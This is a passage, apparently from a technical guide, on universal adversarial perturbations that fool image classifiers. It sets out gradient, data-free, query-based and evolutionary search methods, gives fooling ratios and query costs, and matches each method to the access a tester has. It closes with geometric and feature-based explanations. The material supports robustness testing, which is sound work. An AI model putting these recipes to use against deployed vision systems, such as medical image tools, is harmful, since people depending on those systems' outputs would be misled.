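Here k(x) stands for the list of logits, not the label. The similarity is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For example, it is about 0.47 for the logits (8, 2, 0) and (2, 8, 0). Because the similarity lies between −1 and 1, no single image can dominate the average, and the loss doesn't have to be capped. A low similarity doesn't guarantee a new label, but the perturbation changed 97.4% of labels on VGG-16. The search took about a minute for 1,000 updates on one graphics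 processor, whereas the 2017 algorithm takes hours.

Gradient aggregation, from Liu and colleagues, deals with a weakness of the sign function. Suppose two successive batches give these gradients for four entries of v:

| | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First gradient | −0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Second gradient | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.01 |
| Sum of the two signs | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
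| Sign of the sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Entries 1 and 4 have by far the largest gradients, but ordinary sign steps leave both unchanged because a tiny negative gradient cancels a large positive one. Adding the gradients before taking the sign moves all four entries in the right direction.

Larger batches also make the gradients steadier, but Liu and colleagues found that very large batches produce perturbations that work less well on new images and networks. They suggest that the noise in small batches helps the search escape poor solutions. Their method is designed to keep both advantages. For VGG-16, it takes a batch of 250 images, makes a temporary copy of v, and moves the copy through 100 trial steps on random groups of 10 images, adding up the raw gradients along the way. It then discards the copy and moves v one step in the direction of the sign of the total.

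Gradient aggregation takes much more computation than plain ascent. In the 2025 comparison, it took 1 hour 29 minutes on VGG-16, against 28 minutes for capped gradient ascent. The extra computation alone might explain the better results, so Liu and colleagues tested this by keeping the final trial copy as the new v, which uses as many gradient calculations. The result was clearly worse.

That comparison puts the fooling ratios side by side, all with an ℓ∞ budget of 10:

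| Method | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 algorithm | 93.30% | 78.90% | 78.30% | 77.80% | 84.00% | 82.46% |
| DF-UAP | 96.17% | 88.94% | 94.30% | 94.98% | 90.08% | 92.89% |
| Cosine loss | 96.50% | 90.50% | 97.40% | 96.40% | 90.20% | 94.20% |
| Gradient aggregation | 96.99% | 90.64% | 97.83% | 96.56% | 92.86% | 94.98% |

The averages rise steadily, but the first three rows come from the methods' own papers and the last comes from a new run. The 93.30% in the AlexNet column was measured on CaffeNet, a closely related network. When Liu's team and the 2025 team ran the 2017 algorithm themselves, it averaged 79.0% and 69.4%, respectively, over the five networks.

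The table also leaves out capped gradient ascent, which averages 92.8% in Liu's runs and 91.7% in the 2025 runs, about the same as DF-UAP. Most of the improvement since 2017 therefore came from switching to mini-batch gradients. With 10,000 images and full access to the network, the later changes added only two or three points.

It is even less certain which method is best. Liu and colleagues report 95.93% for their own method with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. DM-UAP, the best method in the 2025 paper, alters the network and the images during the search and averages 95.92%.

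### Results on newer networks

The five networks in the table date from 2012 to 2016 and are all convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the picture. Many current systems instead use vision transformers, which cut the picture into square patches and process each patch using information from all the others. The fooling ratios of around 95% may not hold for transformers. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026), which attacks a transformer that reconstructs scenes in three dimensions, cites several recent studies that found limitations when universal perturbations designed for convolutional networks are used on vision transformers.

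In their 2025 comparison, Zhang and colleagues computed perturbations on four transformers but tested the perturbations only on convolutional networks. The results therefore measure how well the perturbations transfer, not how vulnerable transformers are to them.

A gradient attack produced the perturbation that severely impaired UNI2-h, a vision transformer for tissue analysis. Wang and colleagues used a cosine loss on the network's internal features and found the perturbation in about 13 minutes with 900 training images. The pattern often has a visible grid, which they attribute to the way the transformer divides the picture into patches. So at least some transformers are very vulnerable to a standard gradient search, although a specialised network for tissue images may not be typical.

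How a network learned its features also matters. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, compared seven self-supervised networks, which learn from unlabelled pictures, with an ordinary supervised one. All eight were versions of ResNet-50, a convolutional network. Universal attacks cut the supervised network's ImageNet accuracy by 50% of its original value, and that of the most resistant self-supervised network, MoCoV3, by 38%. The team also tested transformer versions of two of the self-supervised methods. The change made MoCoV3 less robust and another method, DINO, more robust, so knowing that a network is a transformer is not enough to predict how it will hold up. (The second comparison concerns robustness in general and doesn't single out universal attacks.)

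Attacks on models that take several images as input at once can use more than one universal perturbation. In *LAMP*, using two instead of one raised the success rate considerably, but adding more made little difference.

A tester with a current network should therefore run the search on that network instead of relying on a published figure. The cosine loss is a convenient starting point because it needs no labels and Wang and colleagues have used it successfully on transformers.

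### When the search fails

A low fooling ratio can mean that the network is robust or that the search went wrong. The common failures leave recognisable signs.

**Too few images.** The usual sign is a perturbation that works well on the building images and badly on new ones. The 2025 runs show how much is at stake. These are average fooling ratios on the validation images, over the same five networks:

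| Method | 500 building images | 10,000 building images |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 algorithm | 27.1% | 69.4% |
| Capped gradient ascent | 60.4% | 91.7% |
| Gradient aggregation | 77.9% | 95.0% |

Gradient ascent did worst on ResNet-152, where the ratio fell from 90.3% to 18.9%, so a tester who had tried only 500 images might have concluded that the network was robust.

Part of this drop may come from too few updates. With Zhang and colleagues' settings of 20 passes and batches of 125, 10,000 images allow 1,600 updates of v and 500 images allow only 80. A search that stops too early also does badly on the images used to build v, so a tester can compare the scores on those images and on new ones to tell whether the search had too few updates or too few images. Shafahi and colleagues made 100 passes with 500 images and 10 with several thousand, but their attack still became much stronger when there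 were more images than classes, which suggests that the number of images matters apart from the number of updates. Both Liu's team and the 2025 team found that the gains from more images eventually level off.

A tester who cannot get more images can vary the ones available. The KAIST team blames overfitting for the weak results with small sets, and counters it with random crops, flips and small rotations. With the cosine loss, they changed 96.0% of labels on VGG-16 using only 64 images, and 93.5% using 32. Their result doesn't separate the effect of the loss from that of the extra variety, but it shows that a strong test is possible with a small set of images.

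Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) updates v by adding the raw gradient multiplied by a fixed step size, but these steps are too small. Shafahi and colleagues tested it on a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 95.2%, using 5,000 images to build the perturbation and a budget of 8. Plain SGD reduced accuracy to 42.56%, compared with 13.79% for sign steps, 13.30% for Adam, and 13.08% for SGD with momentum.

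This is probably because a confident network has a loss close to zero and a very small gradient, so raw steps hardly change v at the start. A sign step of one grey level changes every entry by one level however small the gradient is, so eight steps can use up a budget of 8. If most entries of v are still far below the budget when the search ends, the steps were probably too small. Viewing v as an image can also help. The SGD perturbation looked like noise, while the stronger ones had clear geometric shapes and checkerboard patterns.

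**One image dominates the loss.** The average loss keeps climbing but the fooling ratio stays flat. Printing each image's loss will show whether a few images make up most of the total. In the example with losses of 30, 0.1 and 0.1, one image accounts for 99% of the total. Shafahi and colleagues found that the attack on the ImageNet network Inception-V3 worked better when each image's loss was capped at 9 than with no cap. They repeated the experiment on five random sets of images.

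The cap has to apply to each image's loss before averaging. Capping the batch average instead reduces 10.07 to 9, which is still above 4, so the wrong perturbation still scores higher. The gradient for that batch also becomes zero, so v doesn't change until another batch updates it.

**Steps that cancel out.** If successive gradients point in very different directions, sign steps can undo one another, as in Liu's four-entry example. Liu and colleagues measure how well successive gradients agree by their cosine similarity, which is low for small batches. A larger batch is the easiest remedy to try. Gradient aggregation takes longer to run and is worthwhile mainly when images are scarce. In the 2025 runs, it added 17.5 points to capped gradient ascent with 500 images, but only 3.3 with 10,000.

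## Searching without training images or without gradients

A tester who has the weights can find a strong perturbation for most convolutional networks without any of the training images. If the tester has images but not the weights, they can only submit pictures and read the network's outputs, which takes many queries and usually gives a weaker perturbation.

The usual terms for these searches, "data-free" and "black-box", can mislead. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) found that supposedly black-box attacks often rely on the target's training dataset or on the number of classes it distinguishes. Data-free methods calculate gradients without photographs, but several use photographs to choose settings or to decide when to stop. A test report should therefore list every image and every fact about the network that the search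 used.

### Maximising the network's activations

Without photographs, the search has no labels to change. Fast Feature Fool, the earliest data-free method, instead tries to make the network's filters respond strongly to the perturbation itself, so that they carry less information about the photograph beneath it. Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, feed v into the network on its own and minimise

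−log( a₁(v) · a₂(v) · … · a_K(v) )

where aᵢ(v) is the average activation, or strength of response, in convolutional layer i. They multiply the averages because a sum can grow through one layer alone. With two layers, activations of 10 and 0.5 have a larger sum than 4 and 4 (10.5 against 8) but a much smaller product (5 against 16).

The search starts from random noise and clips v to the budget of 10 after each step. Most entries soon reach the limit, where further steps have no effect, so the search shrinks v to half the budget every 300 steps. It took 54 seconds on CaffeNet and 128 on GoogLeNet, compared with about 3,900 and 13,800 for the 2017 algorithm. The team used 1,000 held-out images to decide which version of v to keep.

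A weakness of Fast Feature Fool is that it optimises v for an input with values between −10 and 10, although in use v is added to a photograph with pixel values from 0 to 255. Its successor, GD-UAP, instead adds v during the search to random noise with the same mean as the training images and roughly the same range. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, found that the noise raised the fooling ratio by more than 10 points on average. They used 1,000 photographs from an unrelated dataset to choose the final perturbation.

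GD-UAP's loss doesn't involve labels, so the method also works on networks built for tasks other than classification. It cut the average overlap between predicted and true regions from 46.2% to 10.4% on FCN-Alex, which assigns a category to each pixel.

### Building stand-in images

A network's weights depend on its training images, so a tester can use the weights to construct rough substitutes for those images. Mopuri, Uppala and Babu call these substitutes class impressions in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack* (2018). To make one for "squirrel monkey", they start from random noise and change it by gradient ascent to raise the network's confidence that it shows a squirrel monkey. They rotate, crop and rescale the image along the way so that the result doesn't depend on exact pixel positions. Each run stops at a confidence drawn at random between 55% and 99%, which gives a mixture of easy and hard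 examples.

The team made ten impressions for each of the thousand ImageNet categories and used these impressions in place of photographs to compute perturbations. *Mining Data Impressions from Deep Models* (2021) applied a later version of the idea to small networks trained on images of digits, images of clothing, and CIFAR-10.

The table gives fooling ratios on the ImageNet validation images, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10. The last two rows use real training images.

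| Method | CaffeNet | VGG-F | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Feature Fool | 80.9% | 81.6% | 56.4% | 47.1% | 43.6% | 29.8% |
| GD-UAP with noise | 87.0% | 91.8% | 71.4% | 63.1% | 64.7% | 37.3% |
| Class impressions | 89.0% | 92.4% | 75.3% | 71.6% | 72.8% | 60.7% |
| GD-UAP with real images | 91.5% | 92.6% | 83.5% | 77.8% | 75.5% | 66.7% |
| 2017 algorithm | 93.3% | 93.7% | 78.9% | 78.3% | 77.8% | 84.0% |

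Class impressions come within seven or eight points of the 2017 algorithm on average, but most of the gap comes from ResNet-152, the deepest network.

Images from another dataset can also replace the training images, but they worked badly with the 2017 algorithm. When Mopuri and Garg gave it pictures of scenes instead of ImageNet pictures, its perturbation for GoogLeNet changed only 28.2% of labels, half as many as Fast Feature Fool changed without any pictures. A mini-batch gradient search might work better with images from another dataset, since it is much stronger than the 2017 algorithm on GoogLeNet.

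### The newest data-free methods

The pseudo-semantic method that Lee and colleagues published in 2025 uses the perturbation as its own source of images. Random noise contains no objects, but a half-finished perturbation already resembles some to the network. In one case the network labelled a whole perturbation "safe" and cropped regions of it "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". The method repeats these steps up to 10,000 times:

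1. Add the current v to random noise, cut out ten regions and enlarge each to full size.
2. Add v to each region, then rotate, rescale or shuffle the result.
3. Measure the activations, giving more weight to regions where v has changed the network's output least.
4. Update v to raise the weighted activations, then clip it to the budget.

With full access to the network, this data-free method reached an average fooling ratio of 90.0% on AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. Gradient aggregation with momentum, which uses real images, averages 95.9% on the same five networks, so the gap on older convolutional networks is now about six points. When perturbations computed on one network were tested on the others, the data-free method did better for four of the five source networks.

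The method achieved a fooling ratio of 86.6% on ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, but only 9.5% on the vision transformer DeiT3, about what random noise achieves on the older networks. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because the method was designed for convolutional networks. A low data-free score on a transformer does not show that the transformer is robust.

Published figures for older data-free methods can also be inconsistent between papers. Lee and colleagues list GD-UAP at 90.0% on VGG-16 and 45.9% on GoogLeNet, but the original GD-UAP paper reports 63.1% and 71.4%, respectively.

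Data-free search has also spread beyond classifiers. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) describes a universal perturbation that protects photographs against AI editing. The search adds the perturbation to random noise or jigsaw patterns and adjusts it to move the editor's interpretation of them towards a single target image. The paper reports that this works without real photographs, although using them can make the effect stronger and more consistent.

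### Singular vectors, for a handful of images

A tester with only a few images can look for the direction in which a small change to the input most disturbs an early layer. Yan and Tian (2025), in *Data-Free Universal Attack by Exploiting the Intrinsic Vulnerability of Deep Models*, credit this approach to Khrulkov and Oseledets (2018).

Let h(x) be the list of activations in the chosen layer. For a small v,

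h(x + v) ≈ h(x) + J(x)v

where the Jacobian J(x) is the table of rates at which each activation changes with each input number. The goal is the v of a given length that makes the sum of ‖J(x)v‖² over the images as large as possible. That v is the top right singular vector of all the Jacobians stacked into one tall matrix.

The power method finds v iteratively, starting from a random vector. Each round multiplies v by J(x) and then by the transpose J(x)ᵀ for each image, adds up the results, and rescales the total to the original length. Suppose there is one image, and the layer triples the first entry of v and leaves the second unchanged. Each round then multiplies the first entry by 9, so before rescaling, (1, 1) becomes (9, 1) and then (81, 1). After a few rounds, v points almost entirely along the direction that the layer stretches most.

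For a picture of 150,528 numbers, the matrix JᵀJ would have about 22.7 billion entries, but the method never has to write it out. Automatic differentiation can multiply a vector by J or Jᵀ directly, at a cost similar to that of a pass through the early layers. For an ℓ∞ budget, the rescaling step changes to

v ← ε · sign( Σ J(x)ᵀJ(x)v )

This step never lowers the sum of squares, but it can settle on a v that isn't the best. The approximation also gives v and −v the same score, so both are worth testing on the real network.

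The method needs no labels and uses only the weights up to the chosen layer. However, disturbing an early layer doesn't guarantee a wrong answer. For a tester with the whole network, the KAIST team's cosine-loss search is a strong alternative that works with a few dozen images.

Yan and Tian's own method, IntriUAP, uses singular vectors without any images. A network alternates linear layers, which multiply their input by a fixed matrix W, with nonlinear operations. For a linear layer, the Jacobian is W itself, whatever the image. The common nonlinear operations never increase the distance between two inputs, so only the linear layers can amplify a perturbation. The search maximises

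Σ |⟨δₖ(v), sₖ⟩|

where δₖ(v) is the perturbation as it reaches linear layer k, and sₖ is the direction that this layer stretches most.

The theory behind IntriUAP gives an upper limit on the amplification, which is the product of each layer's largest stretch. A real perturbation may fall far short of this limit, because one layer's output may not point in the direction that the next layer stretches most. The theory therefore explains why the search is reasonable but doesn't guarantee a high fooling ratio. In practice, Yan and Tian report that the results are competitive with other data-free methods, and that success drops by only 4% when the attacker can see just half of the linear layers.

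### Training a generator

The searches described so far produce one perturbation per run. A generator is a second network that turns a short list of random numbers into a perturbation, so once trained it can produce as many as the tester wants, each in a single forward pass. Hayes and Danezis trained one in 2017. In 2018, Omid Poursaeed and others introduced GAP, and Mopuri and others introduced NAG. All three generators need training images, but the class-impression team trained a similar one on its stand-ins for them.

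Training updates only the generator's weights, not the attacked network's. NAG's fooling loss is −log(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to its original label after the perturbation. The loss is 2.3 when p is 0.9 and about 0.1 when p is 0.1.

With this loss alone, the generator could learn to produce the same strong perturbation every time. As Chaubey and colleagues explain in their survey, NAG therefore has a second loss that encourages diverse perturbations. NAG adds two different perturbations to the same image, and this second loss falls as the network's responses move further apart.

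Mopuri and colleagues used the same pair of losses in their class-impression method and measured diversity by the labels given to the perturbed images. On VGG-F, 95% of the predictions were spread over 212 labels, compared with 173 for the 2017 algorithm. They credit the diversity loss, but the two methods differ in several other ways, so a generator trained without that loss would have been a better comparison.

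A variety of perturbations is useful for checking whether a defence has merely learned to recognise one pattern, but it may not be enough to build a defence. When the team retrained a classifier on a mixture of clean images and the generator's output, the generator's success rate fell from 75.3% to 62.5%. Training a new generator against the hardened classifier raised the rate to 68.7%, and further rounds did not make the classifier much more robust.

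### Evolutionary search

Without gradients, a tester can keep a population of candidate perturbations and breed from the better ones. In *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks*, Wang and colleagues use 50 candidates and run the following steps for 64 generations:

1. Add each candidate to the same 64 images and count the errors, with a penalty if the candidate's norm is above the target.
2. Draw small random groups of candidates and choose the best of each group as parents.
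3. Build each child by taking every entry at random from one parent or the other.
4. Replace about 0.5% of the entries in some children with new random values, and set others to zero if the norm is still too high.

The search changes the images every four generations so that the candidates don't adapt to a single batch. It also discards all the parents. An earlier version kept the best candidate from each generation, and a large perturbation from the first generation remained the top-ranked candidate for the rest of the run.

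The paper doesn't give a query count, but testing 50 candidates on 64 images for 64 generations takes 204,800 queries. The resulting perturbation reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy to 40.6%. Shafahi and colleagues' gradient ascent reduced the same architecture's accuracy to 19.8% with ten passes over 5,000 images, or 50,000 image evaluations, each with a gradient. The comparison is rough because the two methods limited the perturbation's size differently, but evolutionary search needed about four times as many evaluations for a much weaker result.

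The run mainly made the perturbation smaller. Its norm fell from about 110 to 40 on the rescaled pixel values, while the error rate in the paper's illustration rose only from 51.6% to 54.7%. GoogLeNet gets about 30% of clean images wrong, so the perturbation added roughly 25 percentage points to the error rate.

### Estimating the gradient from queries

If the network returns probabilities and not just labels, a tester can calculate the loss and estimate its gradient. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients*, move v a small distance μ in each of q random directions u₁, …, u_q and see how much the loss changes:

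ĝ = (d/q) · Σ [ ( L(v + μuᵢ) − L(v) ) / μ ] · uᵢ

Here d is the number of entries in v. The estimate ĝ then replaces the true gradient in an ordinary projected step.

The gradient is hard to estimate because d is large. For a picture of 150,528 numbers, an estimate from 100 random directions typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.03 with the true gradient. The steps still help on average, but the team's analysis shows that with a fixed number of directions, the search is guaranteed only to get near a solution, however long it runs.

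The paper tests the method on 40 ImageNet pictures from two classes, with Inception-V3 and ResNet-50 as targets, and it did only slightly worse than the same search with true gradients. Forty pictures are too few to show that a perturbation is universal. The number of queries is also unclear, because the paper sets q, the number of directions, to 10 and then describes the query count as if q were 100. Every thousand steps would need 440,000 queries per network with 10 directions, or about 4 million with 100.

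For only a few pictures, attacking each one separately can take fewer queries than searching for a universal perturbation. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports that the Sign Flip Attack, which needs only labels, took an average of 10,522 queries per picture on ResNet-50. The evolutionary search uses about as many queries as attacking 19 pictures this way. The paper also reports that starting each picture's attack from a universal perturbation computed on the public model CLIP cut the average to 2,350 queries, and half of the pictures needed no more than 12.

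### Procedural patterns

A tester can also avoid searching over 150,528 numbers by using a short formula to generate patterns such as stripes, checkerboards or the cloudy textures used in computer graphics. These patterns have only a few settings to search, such as width and angle. Zhang and colleagues at KAIST showed that some repetitive patterns can fool networks without any optimisation.

Trying 20 stripe widths at five angles on 100 pictures would take 10,000 queries, about a twentieth as many as the evolutionary search. The tester should then score the best pattern on new pictures. Checking procedural patterns first takes relatively few queries, but if they fail, a more flexible perturbation may still succeed.

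### Matching the method to the access

| What the tester has | Method to try | Strength and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and thousands of images | Mini-batch gradient ascent | About 95% fooling ratio on older convolutional networks |
| Weights and a few dozen images | Cosine loss with crops and flips | 96.0% on VGG-16 with 64 images |
| Weights but no images | Lee and colleagues' method | 90.0% on older convolutional networks, 9.5% on DeiT3 |
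| Some of the layers | Singular vectors or IntriUAP | IntriUAP loses 4% with half the linear layers |
| Probabilities only | Gradient estimates | At least 440,000 queries per thousand steps with 40 images |
| Labels only | Procedural patterns, then evolutionary search | About 10,000 queries, then about 205,000 |
| No access before the attack | Transfer from a surrogate network | No queries, but success depends on the surrogate |

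## Why one perturbation fools a network on most inputs

The simplest classifier cannot explain a fooling ratio of 85%. Take a linear classifier with two labels, where the label is the sign of f(x) = w·x + b. Adding v to an input gives

f(x + v) = f(x) + w·v

so every score moves by the same amount. Suppose four inputs have scores of 3, 1, −1 and −3, and w·v is −4. The new scores are −1, −3, −5 and −7. The first two inputs change label, and the other two move further from the boundary. Adding −v instead would flip the other two. If the classes are equally common, a universal perturbation can therefore fool this classifier on at most half of all inputs, although a universal direction can fool it on every one.

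More labels raise that limit. A linear classifier with a thousand labels computes a thousand scores, and adding v to an image changes each score by a fixed amount. If v adds 5 to the score for "sloth" and nothing to the others, every image whose top score leads the "sloth" score by less than 5 is relabelled "sloth". A large enough increase would relabel every image except those already labelled "sloth", which make up 0.1% of the total if all labels are equally common. So one vector could in principle fool a linear classifier on nearly every image, by pushing most of them towards the same few labels.

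### Dominant labels

To see how a universal perturbation changed the labels of images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew an arrow from one label to another whenever the perturbation moved most images of the first to the second. For GoogLeNet, the arrows formed separate groups, and nearly all the arrows in each group pointed to a single label, which they called a dominant label. Their algorithm doesn't search for dominant labels, because it uses DeepFool, which moves an image toward the nearest decision boundary.

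The team guessed that dominant labels occupy large regions of the image space. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, tested this guess on a small network that sorts one-second recordings into twelve classes, such as "left", "up" and silence. They computed ten perturbations with an audio version of the 2017 algorithm, and "left" or "unknown" was dominant in nine of them. They then gave the network a million random sounds, and it classified all of them as silence, which was never a dominant class. This counts against the guess, but not decisively, because random noise does not resemble speech, and a label could fill a tiny share of the whole space and still surround most real recordings.

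Several labels can dominate. When the team stopped the algorithm from moving toward "left", "unknown" became dominant in nine runs out of ten. When they excluded both, "up", "right" and "go" became dominant. The average success rate on initially correct recordings fell only from 37.9% to 34.9% and then 33.8%.

The perturbations rarely changed the label of recordings that already belonged to the dominant class, as the linear argument predicts. Other classes can also be hard to fool. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021) reports that a ResNet-18 attacked with one universal perturbation stayed highly accurate on many of 100 classes, and *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) found large differences between ImageNet classes. A tester who cares about particular classes should therefore score them separately.

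### Boundaries that face the same way

Dominant labels describe where the images end up, but not why such a small push is enough to get them there. The 2017 paper looked for the reason in the decision boundary. The shortest perturbation r(x) that changes an image's label is perpendicular to the boundary at the point where it crosses. Dividing r(x) by its length gives a unit normal, which records the way the boundary faces near that image. Moosavi-Dezfooli's team computed unit normals for many images and made them the columns of a matrix:

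N = [ r(x₁)/‖r(x₁)‖ … r(xₙ)/‖r(xₙ)‖ ]

The singular values of N measure how far its columns collectively extend along a set of perpendicular directions. For a two-class linear classifier, all the normals are parallel, so only one singular value is above zero. For random unit vectors, the singular values fall slowly because the vectors are spread almost evenly across directions. For CaffeNet, the singular values fell quickly, so most of the normals lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image.

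To test whether this subspace matters, the team drew a random vector from the span of the top 100 directions, scaled it to an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 and added it to images they had not used to compute N. The vector fooled the network on nearly 38% of these images, compared with 10% for the random control, which was not restricted to the subspace.

A rough calculation shows why the restriction helps so much. A random vector of length 2,000 in n dimensions typically has a component of about 2,000/√n along any given direction. That is about 5 in the 150,528 dimensions of an image and 200 in a subspace of 100 dimensions. The team estimated that random noise needs a norm of about 20,000 to cross the boundary, which implies that the typical image is about 50 from it. So the unrestricted vector usually falls far short, while the restricted one can go well past the boundary if the normal lies mostly in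 the subspace. But if the boundary is flat, a random vector points away from it half the time, which fits a result of 38% better than the 85% that the 2017 algorithm achieved. The team attributed the gap to their algorithm picking a good direction in the subspace instead of a random one.

Quickly falling singular values are weak evidence without the fooling test. When Vadillo and colleagues compared perturbations for the speech network as raw sound waves, the values did not fall quickly. In the frequency-based form that the network processes, the values fell quickly for adversarial perturbations, but also for random noise. Only the fooling test distinguished the two. Random vectors from the top 100 adversarial directions fooled the network on about 48% of recordings, compared with 17% for vectors from the top 100 noise directions.

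### Theorems for flat and curved boundaries

The follow-up paper *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017), later retitled *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations: a geometric perspective*, turned the geometric picture into two theorems. For simplicity, the paper assumes that every image is the same distance from the boundary and sets that distance to 1.

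The first theorem assumes that the boundary near each image is flat, or at least that the region with the original label doesn't extend beyond a flat one. It also assumes that almost every normal lies within a subspace of m dimensions, apart from a small part ξ of its length. Then there is a vector v with

‖v‖ ≤ √(e·m) / ( δ(1 − ξ) )

such that x + v or x − v has a new label for at least a share 1 − δ of images. Here e is 2.718…, the base of natural logarithms.

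The proof shows that a suitable v exists without constructing one. It uses a random v from the subspace, with the length given by the bound. For any one image, such a vector has a large enough component along the normal with probability at least 1 − δ. The fooling ratio averaged over the random vectors is therefore at least 1 − δ, and some vector must have a ratio at least as high as the average.

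This theorem is too weak to explain the results. It allows either sign of v, so it establishes a universal direction, not a universal perturbation. The bound is also loose. Even if the normals lay entirely within a 100-dimensional subspace, fooling 80% of inputs could require a v up to 82 times as long as the distance to the boundary. At a distance of 50, that is about 4,100, twice the ℓ2 budget of the experiments. The authors acknowledge that the subspace for a deep network typically has more dimensions than the network has labels, which makes the bound even larger.

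The second theorem replaces flat boundaries with curved ones. Suppose the region with the original label is a disk of radius 50, and the image lies 1 unit inside its edge. A step at right angles to the shortest way out leaves the disk after √99, or about 9.9, units in either direction. If the boundary were flat, the same step would run parallel to it and never cross it.

The theorem assumes that there is a subspace of m dimensions in which this happens for most directions and almost all images. More exactly, take the flat slice through an image that contains both its normal and a random direction from the subspace. With probability at least 1 − β, the boundary in that slice must curve around the image with a curvature of at least κ, throughout the neighbourhood that v can reach. Then some v with

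‖v‖ ≤ (1/κ)·√( 2 ln(2/δ) / m ) + 1/√κ

changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ − β of images. The same v works for all of them, without a change of sign. The proof again draws v at random from the subspace. In many dimensions, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to any given normal, so it makes the sideways step from the disk example. The 1/√κ term is roughly the length of that step, and the other term allows for vectors that lean slightly the wrong way.

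The follow-up also reports an experiment that distinguishes between the two theorems, using LeNet, a small network trained on CIFAR-10. From 100 images, the team computed the average matrix of second derivatives at the boundary and took the directions in which the boundary curved most. On new images, the boundary was still positively curved along most directions in this subspace. The team then drew random vectors from the subspace, at a fifth of the norm random noise needs to fool the network on most images. These vectors had a fooling ratio of nearly 85%, comparable to that of the 2017 algorithm, which needed at least 2,000 images. Random vectors from the subspace of normals had a clearly lower fooling ratio.

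So for LeNet, at least, almost any direction in the curved subspace gives a high fooling ratio, and the algorithm doesn't need to choose a particularly good one. This also explains why shuffling the images gives such different patterns. The evidence for ImageNet is less direct. Slices through CaffeNet's boundary looked strongly curved along the 2017 perturbation and almost flat along random directions. The curved subspaces of different networks partly overlap, and the team gives this as the reason perturbations transfer between networks.

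### The perturbation as a feature

Zhang and colleagues at KAIST propose that the network recognises the universal perturbation itself, and that the photograph underneath acts as noise. This rival account makes little reference to boundaries.

Their evidence comes from the logits of VGG-19, which they recorded for an image alone, for a perturbation alone and for the two added together. They then measured how strongly the image's logits and the perturbation's logits each correlated with those of the sum. To check that the higher correlation shows which input dominates, they first added pairs of ordinary photographs. When the network gave the sum the label of one of the two photographs, that photograph's logits had the higher correlation in 96% of cases.

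When a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion" was added to an image, the logits for the sum followed those for the perturbation alone and had almost no correlation with those for the image alone. An untargeted universal perturbation also influenced the logits more than the image did, though by a smaller margin. With per-input perturbations, the logits for the sum still resembled those for the image, even though the predicted label was wrong, and the network responded to the perturbation alone as it would to noise. The team concluded that a per-input perturbation forms a feature only in combination with its image.

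If photographs are only background noise, it should hardly matter which ones the search uses. So the KAIST team computed targeted perturbations with photographs from unrelated datasets, and these worked about as well as perturbations from earlier methods that used the original training images. In their 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues extend the explanation to untargeted perturbations by treating the dominant label as a target that emerges from the search.

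The speech experiments are consistent with this. As the algorithm built up a perturbation, its fooling ratio rose together with the network's confidence that the perturbation alone belonged to the dominant class, with an average correlation of 0.79 during the first pass. Vadillo's team then searched, without using any recordings, for faint sounds that the network would confidently assign to a chosen class. Sounds classified as "left" fooled the network on 32.6% of recordings and sounds classified as "unknown" on 30.3%, not far below the full algorithm's 37.9%. Sounds for the other ten classes fooled it on between 16.9% and 25.5%. The team suggests that a class becomes dominant because the network is especially sensitive to its patterns.

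The logit correlations show that the network responds strongly to a faint pattern, but they don't explain why. In a linear classifier with b = 0, the logits of a sum are the sum of the logits, so any perturbation whose logits varied more than the image's would dominate in the KAIST team's sense.

### How universal and per-input perturbations differ

If universal perturbations are features, they might resemble the objects they represent. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) compared targeted universal perturbations with targeted perturbations made for single images. They used a ResNet-18 that sorts ImageNet pictures into ten broad classes, such as birds, cars and fungi, and found two properties that only the universal perturbations have.

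One property of universal perturbations is locality. Researchers cut 64 random patches of 80 by 80 pixels from a universal perturbation and tested each patch alone, scaling the patches to equal norms when their norms differed greatly. The most successful patches were those in which a person could recognize the target, for example a bird's head. The other property is tolerance to shifts. When the researchers moved a per-input perturbation by more than eight pixels, its success rate fell to 10%, which is chance for ten classes, while universal perturbations kept part of their effect.

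But a pattern can look like a bird without helping a network recognise real birds. To measure how much a network can learn about a class from perturbations, Park's team used a test from earlier work on per-input perturbations. They took each training picture, chose a target class at random, added a perturbation towards that class and relabelled the picture with the target. A picture of a dog might now have the label "bird", with only the perturbation having anything to do with birds. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It got 74.5% right when trained with per-input perturbations, but only 23.2% when trained with universal ones.

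The team also computed each perturbation from groups of different sizes, between the two extremes:

| Images sharing a perturbation | Accuracy of the new network |
|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% |
| 2 | 57.1% |
| 8 | 57.4% |
| 16 | 34.3% |
| 32 | 21.8% |
| 256 | 19.1% |

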